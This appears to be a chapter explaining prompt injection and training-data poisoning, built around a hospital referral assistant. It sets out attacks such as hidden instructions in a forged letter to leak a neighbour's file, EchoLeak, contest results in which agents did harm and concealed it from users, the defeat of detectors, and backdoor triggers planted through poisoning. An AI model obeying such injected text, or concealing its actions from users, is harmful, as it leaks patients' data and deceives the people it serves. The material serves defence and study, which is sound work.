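Before the model proposes a level, the hospital's software assembles a prompt, the complete text that the model receives. It begins with the system prompt, in which the operator has written standing instructions, such as to propose a level from 1 to 5 and never to disclose one patient's data to another. The nurse's request comes next, then the doctor's letter, then anything the record search returned. The software turns all of this into a single row of tokens. If the system prompt has the tokens $s_1,\dots,s_a$, the nurse's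 request $u_1,\dots,u_b$ and the letter $d_1,\dots,d_c$, the model computes

$$p_\theta\big(\text{next token}\mid s_1,\dots,s_a,\;u_1,\dots,u_b,\;d_1,\dots,d_c\big)$$

for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the row and runs the model again.

The letters $s$, $u$ and $d$ are only labels for the reader. The model receives one sequence of $a+b+c$ tokens, and nothing in the calculation gives the first $a$ tokens authority over the last $c$.

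Developers try to give the system prompt authority over the rest of the prompt through training. They put markers between the parts of the prompt and reward the model for obeying the system prompt when another part contradicts it. This usually works, but the model has learned a tendency from examples, and wording that differs enough from those examples can overcome it.

Even if the model always knew who had written each word, it would still have to work out which requests the sender is entitled to make. An assistant that ignored every request in a referral letter would not be much use, because many are legitimate. A family doctor may write "please see him today" or "please compare this with his ECG from March". Whether the doctor is entitled to make such a request depends on the hospital's rules, which the letter doesn't contain.

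### The comparison with SQL injection

A familiar problem in website security looks much the same. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose the hospital's website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a command that looks up appointments. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it and list every patient.

Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname and sends the surname separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a surname.

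In the December 2025 blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against expecting a remedy for language models like the one for SQL injection. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token. Training it to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection.

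David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy. In IT security, that is a component that has more privileges than an attacker and can be tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and limit the consequences. If the remaining risk is too high, they may have to do without a language model.

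His post doesn't prove, or claim to prove, that a fix is impossible. Someone may build a model that takes instructions and data through separate channels, although the letter would still have to influence the answer. His advice holds either way, because nobody has a reliable boundary between instructions and data now. He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected against it.

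### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model himself. For example, a patient using a hospital's chat service might tell it that he is a doctor and that the rules about other people's records do not apply to him. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in a letter, web page or e-mail that an innocent user then has the model read, so the attacker doesn't need access to the model.

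A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get output that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, which go against the developer's intentions, from prompt injections, which go against the user's. Jailbreaks usually concern material that could harm the public, while prompt injections harm particular users by leaking their data or changing their files.

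This distinction fits indirect injection but not the patient in the chat service, who is himself the user and defeats the hospital's intentions. Indirect injection is probably the greater worry for the referral assistant, because anyone can send a letter, while the nurses have little reason to attack the assistant.

### What the same letter can do in different hospitals

Suppose a man forges a referral to a hospital and gives his own e-mail address as the referring practice's. In white type below the signature, he tells the hospital's assistant to move this patient to the front of the queue, look up his neighbour's file and include it in the reply to the practice. If the model follows these instructions, what happens next depends on which systems the hospital has connected to it.

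| What the assistant can do | Worst result of the hidden instructions |
|---|---|
| Propose a level to the nurse | A wrong proposal, which she may notice |
| Also enter levels in the waiting list | Seriously ill patients wait longer |
| Also search all patient records | The neighbour's file appears on the nurse's screen |
| Also send e-mails to any address | The neighbour's file reaches the attacker |

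The model and the letter are the same in every row. To cause the leak, the attacker needs the assistant to read his text, have access to confidential data and have some way of sending that data out. The hospital can prevent this leak by removing any one of these three conditions, but removing e-mail would not protect the waiting list.

It can be hard to tell whether an assistant can send information outside the system. Even an assistant without an e-mail tool may write an answer that another program displays, and that program may contact the internet automatically.

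### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's e-mails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that a single e-mail from outside the organization could make Copilot leak internal data. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak.

The employee did not have to click on anything. When he later asked Copilot about something confidential, it could retrieve the attacker's e-mail along with internal documents and follow the e-mail's instructions. The program that displayed the answer then automatically sent the data to the attacker in a web request. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), describes how the attack got past several Microsoft protections that should have prevented this: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers and a list of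 permitted web addresses.

Aim Security reported the problem privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June 2025. Customers had nothing to install, so the German government's worry about operators who update late did not apply, though it would for a hospital that runs the assistant on its own machines.

Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak vulnerability at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The EchoLeak entry in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, records no exploitation but lists the attack as automatable. Microsoft also reported no known use against customers.

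EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but nobody has shown that it had victims. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which someone weaponised a prompt injection to take data from a production system, and write that such attacks had been considered largely theoretical. "Weaponised" is a strong word for a demonstration that was reported privately. The claim to be first is also doubtful, because Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, cite work from 2024 that had already shown indirect injections against products in use.

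Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, Shadowleak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research function when a user had connected it to Gmail. A specially written e-mail could make the agent search the inbox, put what it found into a web address and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might not record it. A hospital would have the same problem if its supplier ran the assistant in the supplier's data centre. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

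### Two public contests

Demonstrations like these show that an attack can work, but not how often it does. The largest measurements come from red-teaming contests, in which organisers pay volunteers to attack AI agents.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the testing company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports on a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built from 22 models to break rules. The agents had simulated tools and worked in 44 scenarios, each with rules to follow. In one example, an attacker got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. An automated judge assessed each submission first, and experts from the UK and US government institutes could review appeals.

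The participants succeeded more than 62,000 times and made every model break its rules in every scenario. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1 per cent of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent. The gap also appears in all three kinds of harm for which the organisers give both rates, so the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain it. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised payment, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. One possible reason for the gap is that developers had trained their models mostly to refuse bad requests from users.

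Some of the most common successful attacks imitated the parts of a prompt that models learn to trust. Attackers wrote text that looked like a new system prompt, the model's own earlier reasoning or the start of a new session. This is what one would expect if a model identifies authoritative text by how it looks.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios when each scenario was attempted once, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios when given ten attempts. Every attack had already worked on at least one model, so the figures apply to an attacker with a collection of proven attacks, not one starting from scratch. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

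Dziemian and colleagues describe a later Gray Swan contest for indirect injections only. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also concealed it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, a successful attack made the agent mark an e-mail about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

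The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 27.1 per cent reported for the earlier contest isn't comparable with these rates, because it counts sessions, in which an attacker could try many times. Per attempt, the success rate was about 3.4 per cent in the earlier contest and 3.2 per cent in the later one. These two rates aren't really comparable either, because the earlier contest included direct attacks and did not generally require concealment.

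Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since the participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would often have to guess both. The results may not be a true upper bound, though, because a skilled team with months to spend might do better than volunteers did in a few weeks. Most of the models also ran without the extended reasoning that users can normally switch on.

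Newer models have replaced many of those in the contest. Gray Swan repeated it several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies another language model. Repeating the contest with new scenarios makes sense because developers can train models against known attacks.

### One per cent per attempt

A rate of 1 per cent sounds low. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is

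$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.5, where 0.5 per cent of single attempts succeed, and a chance of more than 99.9 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 8.5 per cent do.

Real attempts aren't independent, so sending the same failed letter a hundred times is unlikely to achieve much. The 1 per cent failure rate may also be an average over very different systems. If one hospital in ten has an assistant that fails 10 per cent of the time and the other hospitals' assistants never fail, the average is still 1 per cent, but 100 attempts on each hospital will succeed at only about one hospital in ten.

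Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. He can reuse a letter that works, and he can learn from the model's answers. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a test of 21 scenarios in which an attacking language model reads the defending model's earlier answers and changes its approach. In the first round alone, the attacks succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time, so a supplier who tested with single attempts could report an almost perfect result.

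In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. The participants as a group did not run out of ideas. But a few skilled people had a disproportionate share of the successes, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular attacker can do.

An attacker usually has to refine his attack, and the hospital may notice a hundred strange letters. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason. But an attacker who can rent the same model elsewhere can make most of his failed attempts where the hospital won't see them.

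### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Many defences try to stop the model from following hidden instructions. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against prompt injections or jailbreaks. Attackers' reported success rates against most of these defences had originally been near zero, but the earlier tests had mainly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attacks.

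The researchers chose an attack for each defence that they thought likely to beat it. In one type of attack, a program proposes a text, scores how close it came to succeeding and has a language model write variations on the best ones. In another, the attacking model itself learns from the scores. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the twelve defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. These are the results of the search program for defences against prompt injection:

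| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector blocks suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Also a separate detector | 71% |
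| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On a fixed list of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1 per cent for the two prompting methods and 2 per cent for MetaSecAlign. From those figures alone, a buyer would have thought the problem nearly solved.

After the agent has read the letter and acted, MELON runs the agent again, replacing the nurse's request with one that asks only for a summary of what it has read. If the agent takes the same actions without the nurse's request, the letter must have caused them. An attacker can get around this check by making his instructions depend on the task, so that the agent ignores them when it is summarising.

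Data Sentinel, another of the twelve, gives a test model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the letter. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the letter has probably changed what the model is doing. Nasr and colleagues found texts that passed this check and still got the main model to do a different task.

People were better than a search program at finding hidden instructions that manipulate a language model. On a selected set of cases, the program succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Testing a language model properly therefore requires skilled people, which is expensive. Programs are better than people at altering images to fool a model, because they can compute the best change to each pixel.

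For a hospital, the study by Nasr and colleagues is limited because it tested whether attackers with a lot of computing power could break a defence, not how much effort they needed. By that standard, a filter counts as broken if a team with a data centre can get past it, even if it stops a patient's relative with a word processor. When testing detectors, the researchers also gave the search program the detector's confidence score, which a hospital need not reveal. They still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

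### What these defences cost

The supplier can train a model to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above outside text, which requires almost nothing of the hospital. But the hospital can't inspect the result, and a model trained to distrust instructions in letters may also ignore a doctor who asks for a comparison with an older ECG. Nasr and colleagues add that training on attacks collected in advance prepares a model poorly for new ones, as with adversarial training for image models.

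Marking the outside text also takes little work. The software puts labels around the letter, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. David C considers this worthwhile because it makes an attack harder. However, Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with such defences and those that worked without them.

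An attacker can easily avoid a filter that looks for a few known phrases by rewording the instruction. A filter that blocked anything resembling an instruction would stop many legitimate referrals, and each false alarm would delay a patient. Many of the successful texts in the tests looked like ordinary office procedure, so a detector could not have caught them without also blocking much harmless text.

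Combining several of these layers should still help against careless attackers, but it helps less against someone who can work on one layer at a time, as the researchers did with EchoLeak. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors.

### Limiting tools and data

David C suggests assuming that an attacker can use every tool the model can use. The hospital then considers the worst possible result and restricts the tools with ordinary software, whose rules don't depend on how a letter is worded.

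The record search is a good place to start. The software can take the insurance number from the referral form and load only that patient's file, instead of letting the model type a name. The hidden request then can't retrieve the neighbour's file. But the attacker can still get that file loaded by forging a referral in the neighbour's name. The hospital must therefore also restrict where information can be sent, for example by sending replies only to practices whose addresses its own staff have entered. It must also stop the program that displays the answers from loading anything from outside.

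This makes the assistant less useful. It can no longer find a file when the doctor mistyped the insurance number, or look up a brother with the same heart condition. Somebody also has to maintain the list of addresses.

David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person may do. A family doctor may send a referral but may not search the hospital's records, so an assistant that has just read her letter shouldn't be able to search them either. It could still propose a level to the nurse, but it could page the cardiologist only if the hospital lets any family doctor page him. A hospital that followed the rule strictly would lose much of the benefit of connecting tools. The rule is still a good starting point, because every exception then needs a justification.

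### Asking a person first

The hospital can also require a nurse to confirm risky actions, but this works against hidden instructions only if she sees what the model is about to do. If the model writes the explanation she reads, the attacker can influence it. Attackers in the later contest regularly got agents to do something harmful and then give the user a normal-looking answer. Dziemian and colleagues point out that the full record of an agent's actions is usually too long and complex for people to check.

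The confirmation should therefore come from ordinary software and name the action, the patient and the recipient. A nurse can answer "Send the file of patient B to this address?" with some care perhaps five times a day, but not two hundred, so the hospital should ask for confirmation only for actions it can't undo.

### Fixing the permitted actions before reading the letter

A more radical approach is to decide what the assistant may do before any model reads the outside text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed one such system, CaMeL, in 2025. David C lists their paper among the first major publications on dealing with prompt injection through design.

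In the hospital, such a design could work as follows.

1. The nurse asks for an urgency level and wants the cardiologist paged if the patient has chest pain.
2. A model that sees only her request writes a plan. The system will read the letter, note the symptoms, propose a level and, if chest pain is among the symptoms, page the cardiologist on duty.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and fills in a form with the symptoms and the level.
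4. An ordinary program carries out the plan with the values from the form. It checks each value against fixed rules, for example that no text from a letter may become an e-mail address.

The hidden instructions can still cause errors in the second model's output, but that model can't search records or send anything. No step in the plan fetches the neighbour's file, and nothing in the letter can add such a step. This design is about as close as a language model system can get to a parameterised query, because text from the letter only fills gaps in commands that were written beforehand.

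The protection covers actions but doesn't ensure that the information in the form is true. An attacker can still make the second model report chest pain the patient doesn't have, so that the program pages the cardiologist for nothing, or omit real chest pain, so that the program fails to page him. A forged letter containing lies would do the same without any hidden text. The hospital therefore still needs the nurse for the waiting list.

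The plan also can't include steps that turn out to be necessary only once the letter has been read. If the doctor writes that the last ECG is at another clinic, the system has to stop and ask. For a task like "deal with whatever is in this inbox", hardly anything can be planned in advance. Developers also have to write the rules for what data may go where, and a rule that is too loose lets data leak out again. The design therefore suits repetitive work, such as sorting referrals, much better than it suits the varied work of a general office assistant.

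None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke worked by fixing the actions in advance, so their results don't show whether this approach withstands skilled attackers. To test it, someone would have to look for mistakes in the program and its rules, as with any other software.

### The BSI's advice

In July 2023, the BSI issued a warning, *Indirect Prompt Injections*, that described the problem as an intrinsic vulnerability of language models built into applications. In November 2025, it published a guide, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. In the guide, "evasion attack" covers malicious inputs that get around a language model's safeguards, including hidden instructions, and not just altered inputs to a classifier. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the guide is for developers and IT managers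 in companies and public authorities.

The guide draws on public sources and sorts known countermeasures. These were confirmed to be available in existing tools or software libraries, according to a summary by Deutscher Präventionstag, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), and the guide adds a checklist of basic measures. It does not claim to be exhaustive and predicts that the attacks will change as quickly as the models. *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, published by The Decoder, gives no success rates but reports the BSI's view that even the leading providers struggle to defend their models.

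*BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, by the IT company ayedo, reports that the BSI suggests starting by giving the model as few privileges as possible, labelling data and actions, and structuring the prompt. A hospital with limited time should restrict privileges first, because an attacker who takes over the model can't use privileges it doesn't have. Structured prompts offer weaker protection, since they resemble the marking methods that failed against adaptive attackers.

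In May 2026, the BSI and its French counterpart ANSSI published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. "Zero trust" means that no part of a system gets access just because it is inside the network. The agencies recommend limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical ones.

This advice also makes it easier to test whether a system meets the high security standard the German government demands. A tester can check access rights without finding a hidden instruction that works, whereas nobody can show that a model will resist every such instruction. To do this, the tester replaces the model with a program that calls every tool in the most harmful way it can, then checks which records leave the hospital and which waiting list entries have changed.

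## Corrupted training data and planted backdoors

Hidden instructions affect an assistant only while it is reading them. Data poisoning, which the German government had wanted protection against, has a longer effect. A model keeps the faults it learns from corrupting examples, and every copy of the model has them too.

### What a poisoner can achieve

Swapping the labels on thousands of the hospital's old referrals makes the assistant worse overall. This kind of poisoning is the easiest to notice because accuracy on the supplier's test set also falls. A more careful attacker targets a chosen case without changing general performance, for example by making the assistant always put letters about one rare disease at level 5.

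A backdoor is more flexible, because it works on any input to which the attacker adds the trigger. Suppose the owner of a medical practice wants his patients seen first. He plants a few hundred letters in the training data. Each describes a minor complaint, contains the phrase "warm regards from the lakeside" and is labelled level 1. After training, he can move any patient to the front of the queue by adding the phrase to the patient's letter.

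An attacker who can modify the finished model doesn't need to corrupt its training data. Microsoft (2026), which has built a scanner for backdoored language models, distinguishes malicious code in a model file from a backdoor in the model's parameters. The code runs as soon as someone loads the model, and ordinary malware scanners look for it, but a backdoor in the parameters contains no code for them to find.

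*SilentCall* (2026) studies open-weight agents, which are built on models that anyone can download. It describes training an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent data out. The backdoor was hard to notice because the user got the same answer either way, and a hospital that tested the agent in 2025 would have found nothing wrong with it.

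### How a phrase becomes a switch

A simplified assistant shows how training links a trigger to a behaviour. It decides only whether a referral is level 1. The ordinary words in the letter give a score $s$, and the lakeside phrase adds a further amount $v$. With $t=1$ if the letter contains the phrase and $t=0$ if it doesn't, the probability of level 1 is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+vt)}}.$$

At first $v$ is zero, because the model has never seen the phrase. The practice owner's letters describe minor complaints with a score of −4, so the model gives level 1 a probability of about 2 per cent. But the label on each letter is level 1. After every letter, training changes $v$ by

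$$\Delta v=\eta\,(y-p)\,t,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the label is level 1 and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size, here 0.1. The first poisoned letter raises $v$ by nearly 0.1. After about 50 such letters, the phrase lifts a minor complaint to a probability of one half, and after about 150 to 90 per cent.

Training on the poisoned letters also raises the weights of their ordinary words, but training on thousands of correctly labelled letters that contain the same words lowers those weights again. No clean letter contains the phrase, so $t=0$ for clean letters and training on them does not change $v$. In this model, that holds whether 10,000 or 10 million clean letters come between the poisoned ones.

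A real network has no separate parameter for each phrase, so training on clean data can weaken a backdoor somewhat. Ordinary tests still miss it, because if none of the 2,000 referrals in the test set contains the phrase, $v$ never enters the formula, however large it is.

### Sixty dollars for a piece of a dataset

Much early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do this. Collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, so anyone can buy the domain and put a different picture under the old caption. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or of the similar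 collection COYO-700M, for $60.

The researchers bought six domains for each of ten datasets. They set the domains to return an error message instead of pictures and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures in a copy of LAION-400M on their own computers and trained a model on the result. They succeeded 60 per cent of the time in making it misclassify a chosen picture.

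Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on snapshots of it. Volunteers often reverse vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. The snapshot would then keep the edit even after volunteers had removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5 per cent of English articles, ignoring bans and limits on editing. They also searched two collections for real attacks through expired domains and found none. Six of the ten datasets later added checksums against expired-domain attacks, so the $60 figure is out of date.

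### The study of 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that the amount of poison needed to corrupt a model does not grow in proportion to its training data. Researchers had usually expressed that amount as a share of the data, which made large models seem hard to poison because even 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text.

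Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

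The backdoor was meant to make the model write harmless gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

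Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they planted a backdoor during later training. They taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, which is roughly what happens to $v$ in the simplified assistant.

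Gibberish is probably one of the easier behaviours to plant. In its account of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or get around safeguards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models. Anthropic also argues that the number of documents was never the attacker's main problem, because someone who could guarantee that one web page would enter the training data could just make the page longer.

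### Getting the documents in

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied this harder part of the attack. They estimated the chance that a comment left on a web page becomes training text. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. The program that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 per cent of planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that still contained them passed the usual filters. Multiplying these gives

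$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.13\%.$$

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they think is feasible with automated commenting. They simulated the comments instead of posting them, so websites' spam defences could make the real task harder.

The gibberish might not reach the training data, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. The evidence for the figure of 250 is therefore strongest for a kind of poison that rewriting removes.

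### A backdoor that runs programs

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later planted a backdoor that could do real damage. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor still made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address.

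One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The victim's own folder names supply this trigger, so the attacker has nothing more to do. Given 32 attempts at each request, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once for 92.7 per cent of requests, the middle one for 51.9 per cent and the smallest for 13.1 per cent. When the trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, the largest agent did so for only 10.5 per cent of requests.

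Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of clean tasks. Before the clean training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, and an unpoisoned model averaged 58.3 per cent.

The most effective documents stated the bad behaviour as a fact rather than showing it in action. For example, a routine note about a software change mentioned that a certain path now calls for the command. When the poison consisted of imitation conversations instead, the largest agent's rate fell from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent.

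But a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent requires a lot of documents, roughly 500,000 by the researchers' own figures. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare punctuation marks, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4 per cent of requests. That backdoor was weak, so the figure of 250 documents clearly does not carry over to this kind of attack.

The effect of model size is also unclear. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked better as models grew. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, and found that larger models lost more of it during later training on clean data. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. The two teams tested different behaviours and model sizes, and even their largest models are small compared with those in commercial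 use.

### Inspecting a sample

Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and pays people to read 10,000 chosen at random. On average the sample contains a quarter of a poisoned document. The probability that it contains at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx22\%.$$

An inspector who draws a poisoned document must still recognise it. If he recognises half of those he reads, the chance of detecting one drops to about 12 per cent. Just to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing one, the developer would need a sample of about 120,000 documents, which would take 2,000 hours to read at a minute each.

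Poisoned text is harder to notice when it reads like a dull note about a software change than when it is a page of gibberish. The attacker can also use examples whose labels are correct. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "clean label" for poisoned data that has to pass a person's check of the label. The practice owner could add his phrase to letters about real emergencies, where level 1 is correct. He would need more of these letters than mislabeled ones, because $y-p$ is small when the model already gives level 1 a high probability, so each letter changes the model less.

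Once the inspector finds one letter and knows the phrase, though, an ordinary text search finds the other 249. This doesn't work if the trigger is something a text search can't look for, such as a writing style.

Inspection is much more likely to find planted documents in a small collection. If the 250 letters are among the hospital's own 200,000 referrals, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about a dozen of them. The supplier should therefore have its inspectors concentrate on the referrals, and has to rely on other methods for the web text used to train the language model.

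### Recorded origin and checksums

A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the value. The publisher of a dataset records a checksum for every picture, and anyone who later downloads the pictures discards those whose checksums don't match. If someone buys an expired domain and replaces a picture hosted there, this check reliably keeps the replacement out of the downloaded dataset.

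Requiring an exact checksum match also throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues checked a collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018. Of these, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, presumably because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. A more tolerant checksum that compares how pictures look would keep most of them, but attackers can make pictures that fool it.

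A matching checksum shows only that the file has not changed since someone recorded the checksum. If the file was already poisoned then, it will still match. A general crawl of the web has no trusted earlier copy to compare against.

If the supplier records where each referral came from and which models were trained on it, it can remove everything that came from a practice later found to be dishonest. These records don't help when a trustworthy source contains someone else's text, such as an edit made to Wikipedia just before the snapshot. For that case, Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each article for a day instead of five minutes before completing the snapshot, which would give volunteers time to reverse about 90 per cent of vandalism instead of half. An attacker would then look for articles that few people watch.

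### Filters and trusted reference sets

A filter that removes suspicious documents before training has to be extremely good. If an attacker plants 25,000 poisoned documents, a filter that catches 99 per cent of them still lets through 250. Hu and colleagues point out that a false rule written in ordinary prose also gives a filter very little to recognise.

A trusted reference set is a small collection of data that the developer knows to be clean. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and safeguards, describes defences that use such a set to detect poisoned models, identify poisoned inputs or restore normal behaviour. The hospital could keep 500 referrals whose full history it knows and whose levels two nurses have checked. Before accepting a new batch of training data, the supplier would train one model with the batch and one without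 it, then compare the two on those referrals.

This would reveal a batch full of swapped labels but not the backdoor, since none of the 500 letters contains the phrase. The people who supply the training data also must not have access to the set, or an attacker can poison both.

### Searching the finished model for a trigger

A defender can examine the model instead of the data. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples especially readily. Microsoft's scanner therefore gets the model to produce memorised text, cuts the text into pieces and tries each piece in a prompt. A piece is suspicious if it makes the model's output almost fixed, or if the model concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt. The scanner needn't find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

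The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code in many different ways is harder to find. The scanner also needs the model's parameters, so a hospital that only rents access to an assistant can't scan it. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one safeguard among several.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that ONION and RAP, two methods of finding triggers in a model's inputs, fail when the trigger is a whole added sentence, a writing style or a grammatical pattern. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read part of the trigger from the model's parameters without running the model. It worked on every ordinary backdoor in the test but failed completely when the attacker had planted the backdoor in a way designed to defeat the method.

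Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an outside attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot plant a trigger rule that is impossible in principle to reconstruct. If a certain number of labelled examples is enough to teach the rule to the victim's model, the defender can run the same training on the same number of examples and get the rule too. But the defender needs those examples, and without them the proof doesn't help find the backdoor.

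Someone who controls the training itself can do more harm. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect. For some learning methods, this holds even if the defender has all the parameters and the training data. So a hospital that buys a finished model can't rely only on scanning it for backdoors and also needs to know who trained it.

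### Retraining

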